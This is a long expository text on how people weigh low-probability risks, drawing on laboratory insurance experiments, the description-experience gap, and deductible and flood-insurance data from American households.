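Theil pooled these answers with those from two earlier studies, 491 people in all, and concluded that the original result was an artefact of how Slovic and colleagues had presented the problem. This goes slightly further than the data allow. Only Slovic's group played for points and only Theil's had a version without urns, so any other difference between the studies could also have produced the contrast. Even so, a preference that reverses when the wording changes is weak evidence of a general aversion to insuring against rare losses.

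In 2009, three economists repeated the comparison with real losses. Participants first answered a quiz, for which almost all of them earned $60. Each then made 18 decisions about insuring that money, one of which was chosen at random to count. People bought more insurance against the rarer losses when the expected loss and the markup on the premium were the same. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against catastrophes outside the laboratory, the low probability cannot be the only reason.

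This is the best of the three tests of whether rarity itself puts people off insurance, and apparently it does not. But participants could lose no more than the $60, and the experimenters showed them every risk, so they could not overlook one. Comparing purchase rates can also hide a minority who ignore rare losses among a majority who overweight them.

### Bids that form two peaks

In an experiment reported in *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), people bid for insurance against a loss of real money. An experimenter showed them red and white poker chips, told them repeatedly how many there were of each colour, and put the chips in a bag. If a red chip was drawn, anyone without insurance lost money. When the chance of a loss was 4 in 10, people paid about the expected loss. Below 1 in 10, the bids began to separate into two groups.

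When people bid for insurance against a $40 loss from drawing the one red chip among 100, the fair price was 40 cents. The most common bid was $1.00, and the second most common was zero. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, describe a similar split in two experiments. In one, with a $4 loss and probabilities from 1% to 90%, the split appeared only at 1%. In the other, with a $40 loss and a probability of 1%, it persisted over 50 rounds.

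The experimenters questioned participants in the 1987 study afterwards and found that none had calculated an expected value. McClelland and colleagues propose a single process that explains both peaks in the bids. People first decide whether a risk is worth thinking about, and those who dismiss it bid zero. The others start from how bad the loss would be, then adjust downwards because it may not happen, but not far enough.

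Experience did little to narrow the gap between the groups, although it changed bids within them. Concern fell gradually during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one, even though the odds never changed. Over 100 rounds, a person who always paid $1 spent $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40. A person who never insured would lose more than $100 only if they drew at least three red chips, which has a probability of about 8%. Many of the regular buyers went broke and left the experiment bewildered. McClelland and colleagues infer that dismissing an improbable risk is a better strategy than overestimating it. That holds for repeated losses of $40, but not for a loss that would ruin a person the first time it happened.

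An expected loss of 40 cents may also be too small to think about. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* addresses this objection with an experiment that combined large stakes with very small probabilities. Many participants were still unwilling to pay anything, while many others offered surprisingly large amounts. When the experimenters left the probability vague, fewer people offered nothing, and those who offered money offered more. A threshold can explain part of this result, since vague odds let people imagine that the risk is above p*.

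### An average that describes nobody

Suppose ten people bid for insurance against a 1-in-100 chance of losing $40, for which the fair price is 40 cents. Six ignore the risk and bid nothing, while four bid $1, two and a half times the fair price. The average bid is exactly 40 cents, so an experimenter who reported only the average would wrongly conclude that people weigh a 1% chance correctly.

Averaging can also make a set of abrupt thresholds look like a smooth curve. If everyone who considers a risk gives it the weight w(p), the average weight in a population is

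average weight = F(p) × w(p),

where F(p) is the share of people whose threshold is no higher than p. Thresholds differ between people, so F(p) declines gradually as the probability falls, and the average weight declines gradually too, although each person's weight drops suddenly to zero. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives a weight of 0.0084. If only 12% of people consider the risk, the average weight is 0.001, which is the correct figure. Such a population would seem perfectly rational on average without containing a single person who weighs the risk correctly.

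### When ignoring a risk saves more than it costs

Kunreuther and Pauly argue in *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) that the time and effort needed to learn about a risk create a threshold even for someone who maximises expected utility. An earlier draft, *Ignoring Disaster* (2001), gives a person three options: ignore insurance, incur a search cost S to learn the probability and the premiums on offer, or buy at once from the first insurer. Searching is the best choice only if its expected utility, after subtracting S, exceeds that of the other two.

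The household with $200,000, for example, would pay up to $139 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100,000. Suppose it knows the probability but not the premium, which is equally likely to be $120 or $200.

- Ignoring insurance gains and costs nothing.
- Buying at once gains $19 if the premium is $120 and loses $61 if it is $200, for an average loss of $21.
- Searching lets the household buy only at $120. The average gain is $9.50, minus S.

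If the household values an afternoon spent searching at $50, it should ignore insurance. The gain from searching grows with the probability, while the search cost S stays the same. If premiums rise in proportion to the risk, searching becomes worthwhile at a probability of about 1 in 180, which is this household's p*. This calculation doesn't assume that the household distorts probabilities.

The household with $105,000, by contrast, would have only $5,000 left after the fire, so it would pay up to $319 for the same policy. That is more than either premium, so it should buy without searching. Search costs can therefore excuse ignoring a bearable loss, but they are a much weaker excuse for ignoring a ruinous one. Philosophers have proposed defences of ignoring probabilities below a cutoff that do not depend on search costs.

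Kunreuther and Pauly acknowledge that even their model predicts more insurance than people buy. A premium gives some indication of the risk, so a risk-averse person who trusts insurers to compete could buy insurance without researching the risk. They suggest that many people don't because they expect to be overcharged or have no interest in probabilities. In one experiment they cite, only 22% of participants asked for probabilities when evaluating risky business decisions.

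The model also does not fit the poker chip experiments well. The participants knew the probability and the loss, so they had nothing to search for. They still had to work out a bid, but multiplying $40 by 1% takes little effort, and they had little need to repeat it over 50 rounds of the same problem. Search costs more plausibly explain why homeowners never investigate flood insurance than why someone looking at a bag of chips bids zero.

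People seem to ignore small risks on the road as well as in insurance. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami discuss American and Israeli research on drivers who run red lights to save at most a minute. On the Israeli figures, the risk of death alone should deter a risk-neutral driver who regards dying as at least as bad as losing 69.4 days, or about 100,000 minutes. This implies that running a red light carries about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami conclude that these drivers ignore the risk or seriously underweight it. But drivers may also run a light when they believe the junction is clear, and any mistake would then be in their estimate of the risk rather than the weight they give it.

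### Who uses a threshold?

Botzen, Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2015), in *Divergence between individual perceptions and objective indicators of tail risks*, asked people directly about their thresholds for concern. They surveyed more than 1,000 homeowners in flood-prone parts of New York City by telephone, six months after Hurricane Sandy flooded the city in 2012, and 28% said their probability of a flood was too low to worry about. The share might well have been higher before the storm, since about 70% of the respondents had suffered damage in it.

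People below their threshold were less aware of living in a flood-prone area. They also estimated the probability of a flood at about a fifth lower than otherwise similar respondents did, and the damage at about a sixth lower. The difference in probability was only marginally significant, and it was small compared with the range of individual estimates, which ran from nearly zero to about 70%. If everyone had the same threshold p*, the two groups should have held very different beliefs about the odds. The survey therefore suggests that people differ in how large a probability they will ignore, as well as in how large they think the risk is. People who worried a great deal about flooding gave estimates about 50% higher than those of people who did not, though worry could be a cause or a result of a high estimate.

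An online experiment used insurance bids to measure the probability below which people treat a risk as zero. 1,041 Dutch homeowners imagined having €60,000 in the bank and owning a €240,000 house in a flood-prone area. They then stated the most they would pay to insure against a flood that would cost them €60,000, as its probability rose in nine steps from 1 in 10,000. Fifty-nine people refused to pay anything at any step, and the researchers set them aside. Of the remaining 982, 79.7% would pay something even at 1 in 10,000. Counting the 59, about a quarter of the sample treated that risk as zero.

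Homeowners had lower thresholds if they worried about flooding or expected to regret being uninsured after a flood. Income and education were associated with a higher maximum bid but not with the threshold. The threshold had almost no correlation with the maximum bid, which supports the idea that people decide separately whether to consider a risk and how much to pay if they do. Worry and regret explained only a little of the variation between people. Worry played a larger part in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, where it predicted bids better than people's own estimates of the probability did. *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk* (2019) examines the same emotions and uses the term "probability neglect" for treating a risk as zero.

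The Dutch thresholds are surprisingly low compared with the poker chip results, where zero was a common bid at a probability of 1 in 100. The difference in stakes could explain this, because the search-cost model implies that p* falls as the possible loss rises, and €60,000 is far more than $40. But the Dutch losses were imaginary for almost everyone, and a person who never thinks about floods may name a premium simply to answer the survey question.

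### One formula for both groups

The composite curve that al-Nowaihi and Dhami build from pieces of Prelec's is an attempt to describe both groups. Each piece uses the two-parameter formula,

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

The composite uses an α above 1 for the smallest probabilities, which produces neglect, an α below 1 for larger ones, and an α above 1 again near certainty. β is chosen so that the pieces meet.

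As an illustration, the following table uses a lower piece with an α of 2 for probabilities below 1 in 1,000 and an ordinary Prelec curve with an α of 0.65 above that. The pieces meet when β in the lower piece is about 0.074. The prices are for an otherwise risk-neutral household facing a loss of $100,000.

| Probability | Fair premium | Price under the ordinary curve | Price under the composite curve |
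|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $2,984 | $2,984 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 | $1,449 | $194 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 | $748 | $5.80 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 cents | $404 | 8 cents |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | $226 | 0.05 cents |

The household still overweights a risk of 1 in 100,000 but underweights one of 1 in a million. The amount it would pay falls quickly as the risk shrinks but never reaches zero, whereas a threshold rule would produce a sudden drop.

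The composite curve can produce two peaks in the bids only if its pieces join at different probabilities for different people. A person whose pieces join at 1 in 1,000 would bid about $2.70 to insure against a 1-in-100 chance of losing $40. A person whose pieces join at 1 in 10 would bid about 4 cents, which is easy to mistake for zero or to round down to it. Raising the loss to $100,000 would distinguish this second person from someone who ignores any probability below a fixed threshold of, say, 1 in 50. The second person would bid about $100, while the person with the threshold would still bid nothing.

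## Why do people who learn from experience underweight rare events?

In the gambles and insurance games described so far, an experimenter usually told people the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge a risk from their own experience. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give childhood vaccination as an example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor can look up the same figure, but has also seen many vaccinated children with no ill effects. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure, and may worry about it less than the parents do.

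In experiments with gambles, people who read the odds tend to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it is, while people who learn by trying the options tend to choose as if it were less likely. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

### Three ways to study experience

In a typical experiment, participants see two buttons on a screen and know nothing about what either one pays. One button might always cost 3 points, while the other costs 32 points one time in ten and nothing the rest of the time. Researchers use three set-ups:

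- **Free sampling.** Participants press the buttons as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts.
- **Partial feedback.** Every press counts, and participants see only the result of the button they pressed.
- **Full feedback.** Every press counts, and participants also see what the other button would have paid.

Hertwig and Erev, in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009), report that the gap appears with free sampling, partial feedback and full feedback. Partial feedback, which shows only the outcome of the button a person chose, also produces more cautious choices than full feedback. Someone who loses after pressing a button may avoid it from then on, and so never find out that it is usually harmless. Free sampling avoids this problem because a bad draw loses no money.

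### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues tested 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds and half used free sampling, and each student faced three of six problems. The table shows how many chose the gamble in the four problems where the alternative was a sure amount.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after sampling |
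|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |

The third problem is the closest to insurance. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the sure loss of 3 is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the sure loss, but only 28% of those who sampled did. The students who sampled reversed the fourfold pattern in all four rows.

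Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. Only 25 students per group faced each problem, and points won or lost were worth 2 cents each, so the worst possible loss was 64 cents.

### How small samples hide rare events

The students who sampled made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven per button. The chance of never seeing an event of probability p in n independent draws is

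(1 − p)ⁿ.

A 5% event therefore has a 70% chance of never appearing in seven draws. The table gives this chance for other cases.

| Probability of the event | 7 draws | 20 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 12% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 70% | 36% | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 1% | 93% | 82% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

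If each year counts as one draw, a family that has lived for 20 years in a house with a 1% annual chance of flooding has an 82% chance of never having seen a flood there. It would have to stay about 300 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 years for the 1-in-1,000 fire.

Small samples give the right frequency on average, but most of them understate a rare risk. Suppose many people each press a button seven times, with a 5% chance of a loss on each press. About 70% of them see no loss, 26% see one and 4% see more than one. Anyone who sees a loss has seen a frequency of at least 14%, nearly three times the true rate, which brings the average across everyone to about 5%.

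The students' choices followed their samples. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 students saw the loss in fewer than one draw in ten, and all 12 chose the gamble. Of the 13 who saw it at least that often, only six chose the gamble.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. If people rely mainly on their latest draws, they can underweight a rare event even after drawing a large sample, because the event is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

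### What 70,000 choices show

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people from studies of free sampling and its variants. Choices that implied underweighting were 9.7 percentage points more common after sampling than after reading the odds. By a second measure of the gap, choices that matched the predictions of Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 model were 13.4 points less common after sampling. Both figures are well below the 36-point gap in the 2004 experiment.

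Most people sampled little, with a median of 20 draws across both options. In 36% of cases, at least one possible outcome never appeared. The sampled frequencies matched the true probabilities in only 1% of cases.

When one option was safe, the gap was about 20 points and grew as the rare event became rarer. When both options were risky, it was about 7.5 points, and on one of the two measures it nearly disappeared. Wulff and colleagues suggest that the errors can cancel out when both options contain rare events. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between risky options, so the 7.5-point estimate depends heavily on their designs. The larger gap is more relevant to full insurance, which replaces a risk with a certain premium.

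Researchers have tried to remove sampling error by requiring up to 100 draws, by arranging the draws to match the true odds, or by giving one person's sampled frequencies to another person as stated odds. The gap in these studies still averaged 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also examined choices in their own data where the sampled frequency happened to be close to the true probability. A gap remained in five of the six problems that had enough such choices to test, but these choices were only 1.7% of those they searched.

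The meta-analysis also found that later draws mattered more than earlier ones only when participants decided for themselves when to stop, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. If forgetting were the cause, the effect should have been stronger in the fixed samples, which were usually longer. A better explanation may be that people stop soon after a draw that convinces them, so their last draws tend to agree with their choice.

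Many choices people make after sampling can be explained by a comparison of averages, without a theory of decision weights. People who had seen every possible outcome chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66% of the time, and those who had missed an outcome did so 89% of the time. People who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value 55% of the time. Someone who compares averages doesn't have to estimate a probability, and will give no weight to a disaster that never appeared in the sample.

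### Is the gap only missing information?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that almost all of the 2004 result comes from unrepresentative samples. They say people judge the probability from what they have seen and then overweight it as usual. Under Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, a student who saw the 32-point loss once in ten draws would give it a weight of 0.17 and take the sure loss of 3 points. A student who never saw the loss would give it a weight of zero, because the curve applies only to outcomes the person knows about.

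The 2004 data give this argument some support. Among the 13 students who saw the large loss at least as often as expected, 54% took the sure loss. That is much closer to the 64% among students who read the odds than to the 28% among all those who sampled. Thirteen students are too few to show whether the remaining 10-point difference is real.

Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, add that the two groups know different things about which outcomes are possible and which are certain. Someone who loses 3 points on each of ten draws can't be sure of losing 3 on the next. But other researchers have found a gap between the groups even with complete information. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error can't explain all of the underweighting.

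Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested four possible causes separately. Their 198 participants chose between sure sums and gambles on decks of 40 cards, and always knew the prizes. One group read the proportions of winning cards. Another turned over every card, knew that this was the whole deck, and had a record of the cards on the screen. This group had the same information as the readers in a different form. The other groups each differed from it in specific ways:

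- To test memory, the experimenters removed the record.
- To test the effect of uncertainty about the odds, they did not tell participants that they had seen the whole deck.
- To test sampling error, they also let participants turn over only 18 cards. If the deck has one winning card, it stays hidden 55% of the time.

The overall gap was 9.35 percentage points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. Seeing too few of the rare cards was the only cause that produced a statistically significant gap on its own. People who saw the whole deck generally overweighted rare events, as the readers did, although a small gap remained at low probabilities between the readers and those who saw the whole deck but had no record of it. The experiment is the clearest support for Fox and Hadar's position, but every gamble was for gains, so it did not test rare losses.

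Some studies take the frequencies one person sampled and give them to another as stated odds. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, point out that the second person then has more information than the first. Suppose a company can earn $2 million for certain from an old product, or launch a new one that earns either $12 million or nothing. The launch is better on average if its chance of success is above 1 in 6. A manager who is told that the chance is 20% knows that the launch is better, but one who has only seen one success in five similar launches can't be sure. If every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, there is still a 26% chance that the true rate is below 1 in 6.

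Klingebiel and Zhu therefore added a group who read a record of another person's draws. In their two experiments, about a third of the gap between people who read stated probabilities and people who sampled for themselves also appeared in this group, so that part came from having to infer the probabilities. The rest appeared only in people who sampled for themselves. The odds of an underweighting choice were 1.36 times as high for those who sampled as for those who read the records, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.95. This interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no effect of personal experience.

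Hertwig and Erev report that people underweight rare events even after 100 rounds of full feedback, so missing information cannot explain it. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) studied such repeated choices in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*. In one version, participants chose each round between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, which has the same average loss. Participants estimated the chance of the large loss at above 15%, yet took the risk in more than half of the rounds. They appeared to overestimate the probability of the loss while underweighting it in their choices.

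Most participants seem to have been trying to predict when the next large loss would come. Their estimates fell after a loss and then rose again, although the true chance never changed. This pattern described 77% of participants better than a constant estimate did. Someone who expects the loss in one round out of four, and plays safe only in those rounds, will take the risk 75% of the time. That person's mistake is believing that the losses are predictable, although to an observer it would look like underweighting. When Szollosi and colleagues asked afterwards how many large losses had occurred, the average answer was about 15, and the true number was 18, so people had not simply missed or forgotten them.

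This explanation fits repeated choices better than a single choice after free sampling. The gap probably has different causes in different set-ups. When people sample freely and stop early, the main cause is probably that they miss the rare event altogether.

### Warnings after a long quiet record

People often have both a published figure and years of experience in which nothing went wrong, as the poker chip players did during a long run of white chips. Hertwig and Erev cite an experiment in which people who had read the odds made the same choice repeatedly and saw the results, and their decision weights moved closer to the stated probabilities. Experience can also lead people to abandon a precaution. Many Israeli drivers who had paid for a car radio with a detachable, theft-proof panel stopped detaching it within a year.

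Years without a disaster should reduce belief in a warning, but only slightly if the warning is of a rare event. Suppose a person sees a 50% chance that the yearly risk is 1%, as warned, and a 50% chance that there is no risk. Twenty years without a disaster would have an 82% chance of occurring if the warning is right and would be certain if there is no risk, so the person's confidence in the warning should fall from 50% to 45%. If the warning is of a 10% yearly risk, confidence should fall to 11%, but if it is of a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, confidence should fall only to 49.5%.

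Researchers disagree about how people combine warnings with their own experience. In *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) studied warnings given to people who had already taken a risk safely. According to Hertwig and Erev, the study shows that a warning has more effect before a run of safe and rewarding experience than after it. Harvey and co-authors expected a similar result but found that the amount of earlier experience made no difference. Their warnings even increased risk-taking, perhaps because a warning draws attention to an option that usually turns out well.

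Hertwig and Erev suggest giving people more frequent feedback instead of more statistics. Doctors who take blood without gloves rarely suffer for it, and a severe but rarely enforced penalty would soon lose its effect for the same reason. If colleagues gently remind doctors every time they skip the gloves, the doctors frequently experience a mildly unpleasant consequence. Hertwig and Erev report that this kind of mild, frequent correction has produced lasting increases in precautions.

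### Events that leave no survivors

*Beware of black swans* (De Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014) calls it the "Black Swan effect" when people who learn from experience neglect a rare event completely. Human extinction is the extreme case, because no one alive can have seen it happen, however probable it is.

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with a 1% yearly chance of extinction and another 1,000 with no such risk. After 100 years, about 366 of the endangered planets and all 1,000 of the safe ones still have inhabitants, none of whom have seen an extinction on their own planet. Philosophers disagree about what these inhabitants can infer from their survival. Some think it gives them no evidence about which kind of planet they live on. Others think they should reason as if their planet had been picked at random from the 1,366 that survive, which gives a 73% chance that it is safe. If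 the yearly risk on the endangered planets were 0.1%, that chance would be only just over half.

Some people have seen an ordinary rare danger happen, and others can learn from them. No one has seen human extinction, although near misses and smaller disasters may provide some indirect evidence. Beyond that evidence, people can learn its probability only from descriptions, which in experiments usually lead people to overweight rare events. But people have also lived their whole lives without an extinction, and in experiments, those who haven't seen a rare event in their own samples usually choose as if it could not occur.

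## Why do people insure small losses and leave disasters uninsured?

Insurance records show how people treat risks when their own money is at stake. Many American households pay extra for a low deductible but have no flood insurance. A family that has never seen a flood may choose as if none could happen, as people do when a rare event doesn't appear in a small sample. That would explain why the family has no flood insurance, but not why it pays extra for a low deductible.

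### Flight insurance

In 1961, the economists Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz treated flight insurance as a puzzle for the theory of choice. A family that loses a parent needs the same amount of money whether the parent died in a plane crash or of a heart attack. A traveller who wants more cover should therefore buy life insurance that pays for any cause of death, unless flight insurance costs less relative to the chance that it pays out.

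Overweighting could explain why people buy flight insurance. If a passenger has a 1-in-10-million chance of dying on a flight, the fair price of $100,000 of cover is one cent. An otherwise risk-neutral passenger would pay up to $1.48 under Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula and up to $226 under Prelec's. The purchase alone is therefore weak evidence for either formula.

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993), respondents would pay more for flight insurance that covered only terrorism than for flight insurance that covered any cause of death. No weighting curve can explain this result. Terrorism is one of the causes, so the second policy must be at least as likely to pay, and a curve that rises with probability can't give it less weight. Mentioning terrorism must have changed what people believed or felt about the risk.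 In the same studies, people would also pay more for hospital cover for "any disease or accident" than for cover "for any reason", so naming even ordinary causes was apparently enough to raise the price. These choices were hypothetical, though Johnson and colleagues point to examples from insurance markets that suggest real buyers do the same.

### What a low deductible costs

Most home-insurance customers pay well above the expected value for a low deductible (Sydnor, *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, 2010). *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) gives prices that show how large the gap can be, drawn from 4,170 households that bought home and car insurance from one American company in 2005 or 2006. The table uses the average price and the average chance of a claim for each kind of cover. Comprehensive cover pays for damage to a car from causes other than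 collisions, such as theft or hail.

| Cover | Yearly chance of a claim | Cost of cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 | Expected extra payout | Cost of cutting it from $500 to $250 | Expected extra payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 8.4% | $74 | $42 | $56 | $21 |
| Car, collision | 6.9% | $41 | $34.50 | $54 | $17.25 |
| Car, comprehensive | 2.1% | $23 | $10.50 | $30 | $5.25 |

The expected payouts are upper limits because they are calculated as if every claim exceeded the higher deductible. About 83% of the households had a home deductible of $500 or less. More than half had a comprehensive deductible of $250 or less, although lowering it from $500 to $250 costs nearly six times what it returns on average.

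Economists measure how much a person dislikes risk with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. It is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 1 for someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Estimates from studies of work and investment usually fall between 1 and 3. A household worth $200,000 would need a coefficient of about 170 to pay $74 for the lower home deductible. With that coefficient, it would also turn down a coin flip between losing $850 and winning any sum, however large, which is the kind of absurdity Rabin's proof predicts.

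Sydnor's data lead to the same difficulty. *Risk Preference Inconsistencies across Low and High Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) reports that explaining why households chose a $500 deductible required a risk-aversion coefficient of at least 353 if their wealth was the value of their home. The coefficient fell to single digits only if Sydnor assumed that their total wealth was about $5,000.

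Barseghyan and colleagues could separate risk aversion from distorted probabilities because customers could choose among more than two deductibles. Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim would pay up to $50 to cut its deductible from $1,000 to $500, twice the expected saving. It might be risk-neutral and treat the 5% chance as 10%, or it might use the correct probability and be risk-averse, with a sharply curved utility function. In the first case, it would pay up to another $25 to lower the deductible to $250. In the second, it would pay only $18.61, because a risk-averse household values each dollar of coverage less when the remaining loss is smaller.

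The households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance 11% and a 10% chance 16%. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses gives 6%, 11% and 17%, so over this range policyholders weighted probabilities much as the students who priced gambles in 1992 did. A risk-neutral household with a 5% chance of a claim and a $200 premium for a $1,000 deductible would pay another $25 to lower the deductible to $500. The estimated risk aversion alone raises that to about $35, the estimated distortion of probabilities alone to about $56, and the two together to about $75. Distorted probabilities therefore explain more of the demand for low deductibles than risk aversion does.

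The estimates can't be applied to disasters, because few of the households had a claim probability below 1%. Extending the estimated curve to a 1-in-1,000 fire would give it a weight of nearly 7%, and a risk-neutral household would pay about $6,700 for the $100,000 fire policy. The data also cannot show whether customers overweighted the chance of a claim or overestimated it.

### Two choices in one flood policy

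People who buy flood insurance make decisions about a small loss and a disaster at the same time. Almost all American homeowners who insure against floods buy from the federal National Flood Insurance Program. From 2003 to 2008, they chose a deductible of $500 to $5,000 and a coverage limit (the most the policy would pay) of up to $250,000. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* (Collier, Schwartz and colleagues, 2017) analysed these choices for 103,080 households, whose average chance of a claim was 1.33% a year. About 94% took one of the two lowest deductibles, and 77% insured their home for at least the full cost of rebuilding it.

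Both choices cost much more than they returned on average. At the median prices for $100,000 of cover, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 cost $49 a year and returned at most $6.65. Raising the limit from $75,000 to $100,000 cost $77 a year and returned at most about $20 on a house that would cost $100,000 to rebuild, since only about 6% of claims exceed three quarters of a building's value.

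Expected utility theory predicts the opposite choices. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, 92% of the households would take the $5,000 deductible and 85% would insure less than half the cost of rebuilding. The median premium was 2.7 times the expected payout, and at that price a moderately risk-averse buyer wants less cover. Such a buyer might prefer a deductible well above $5,000, but the programme offered none, so the only way to buy less cover was to lower the limit.

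Probability weighting brings the predictions much closer to what people did. Even Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, estimated from 25 students, correctly predict 56% of the deductibles, although they predict that only 42% of households would fully insure. When Collier and colleagues estimated the weights from the flood policies themselves, households treated the median claim probability of 1.33% as 10% when choosing a deductible and as 3.3% when choosing a limit. Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives 4.8%. Both choices concern the same floods in the same year, so no single mistaken belief or weighting curve can produce both figures.

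In the 2016 analysis of these policies, Collier and colleagues took the preferences that best explained the households' deductibles and used them to predict their coverage limits. Depending on the model, between 75% and 100% of the households would have chosen a limit of zero, which means buying no insurance.

The shape of the value function explains why. In the main model, the deductible choices implied that the pain of a loss is proportional to its size raised to the power 0.036. A loss of $100,000 is then only 18% worse than a loss of $1,000, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88 makes it about 58 times as bad. A household with such a flat value function has little reason to insure against disaster. It would pay a $593 premium to avoid a $100,000 loss only if it gave the loss a weight of at least 83%, and even the heavily distorted weighting implied by the deductible choices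 gives the median chance of a flood claim a weight of only 22%. The coverage limits implied an exponent of 0.413, which makes the larger loss about seven times as bad.

This prediction depends on extending a curve from losses of a few thousand dollars to losses twenty or more times as large. In a 2018 revision of the later paper, Collier and colleagues described a milder conflict, finding that distorted probabilities can explain both decisions for most households, though with different amounts of distortion for each decision. They don't know whether this difference reflects people's preferences, a poor choice of formula or variation between households. Perhaps people treat the deductible and the limit as separate problems, even though they choose both on the same form.

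### The households missing from the data

Everyone in these studies bought insurance. The flood analysis also leaves out policyholders who made no claim, because only the claims records contained the value of the property. A household that treats floods as impossible would appear in neither set of records unless a lender made it buy a policy. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes individuals and firms as often treating severe losses as impossible, which is consistent with the threshold rule and the zero bids for insurance in laboratory experiments.

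According to the Government Accountability Office, 86% of properties at high risk of flooding have no flood insurance. In the area that Hurricane Harvey devastated in 2017, only 17% of homeowners had flood cover, according to *Insuring against catastrophic risks* (Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues, 2023).

Suppose one household in seven buys flood insurance and treats a 1.33% risk as 3.3%, while the other six treat it as zero. A researcher who looked only at the policies bought would conclude that people overweight the risk of floods, while one who looked only at the share of households insured would conclude that people neglect it. The example exaggerates the neglect, since some uninsured households have other reasons for not buying.

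Lenders' requirements could also distort the policy data. Collier and colleagues therefore compared households in the high-risk zone, where borrowers with federally regulated lenders must insure, with households in flood-prone areas where the requirement doesn't apply. The two groups chose very similar coverage limits, so the requirement seems to have little effect on how much cover buyers choose, though the comparison leaves out people who buy none.

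A threshold could also explain why a household might have low deductibles but no flood policy. A household that ignored every risk below 2% a year would think about claims on its home and car insurance, whose average probabilities in the table above are all higher, but not about a 1.33% chance of a flood. Yet most of the Dutch homeowners in the online experiment offered to pay for flood cover even at 1 in 10,000. A threshold as high as 2% would therefore have to come from people not thinking about floods in daily life, rather than from a rule they apply when asked.

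### Demand after a flood

Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that demand for flood insurance in the United States jumps after a flood and then fades, as memories of the flood do. A homeowner can reasonably change their estimate of the risk after a flood, even though one flood does not make another much more likely the next year.

Suppose a homeowner puts the yearly chance of a flood at 1%, as firmly as if 100 years of records showed one flood. A new flood should raise the estimate to about 2%, and ten dry years should then lower it only to 1.8%. If demand for insurance has returned to its old level by then, forgetting is a better explanation than learning. Someone who relies mostly on recent years, as people often do when they learn about gambles by sampling outcomes, would stop worrying much sooner. Sales could also rise for reasons unrelated to belief, for example if lenders check their borrowers'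 policies more carefully after a disaster.

### Explanations that need no distorted probabilities

Flood insurance is too expensive for some households, which can decline it without neglecting the risk. Suppose a household has $200,000 in wealth and a house that would cost $100,000 to rebuild. With a 1.33% annual chance of a flood and average damage of 20.3%, its expected loss is about $270 a year. Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, it should be willing to pay at most a little over $300 a year for full cover, but the median policy with a $1,000 deductible costs $593.

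But prices can't explain low take-up everywhere. Collier and colleagues cite a state-by-state comparison of premiums and claims from 1978 to 2008. Policyholders in Colorado paid about 15 times as much as they received, but those in Mississippi, which Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, received about five times as much as they paid.

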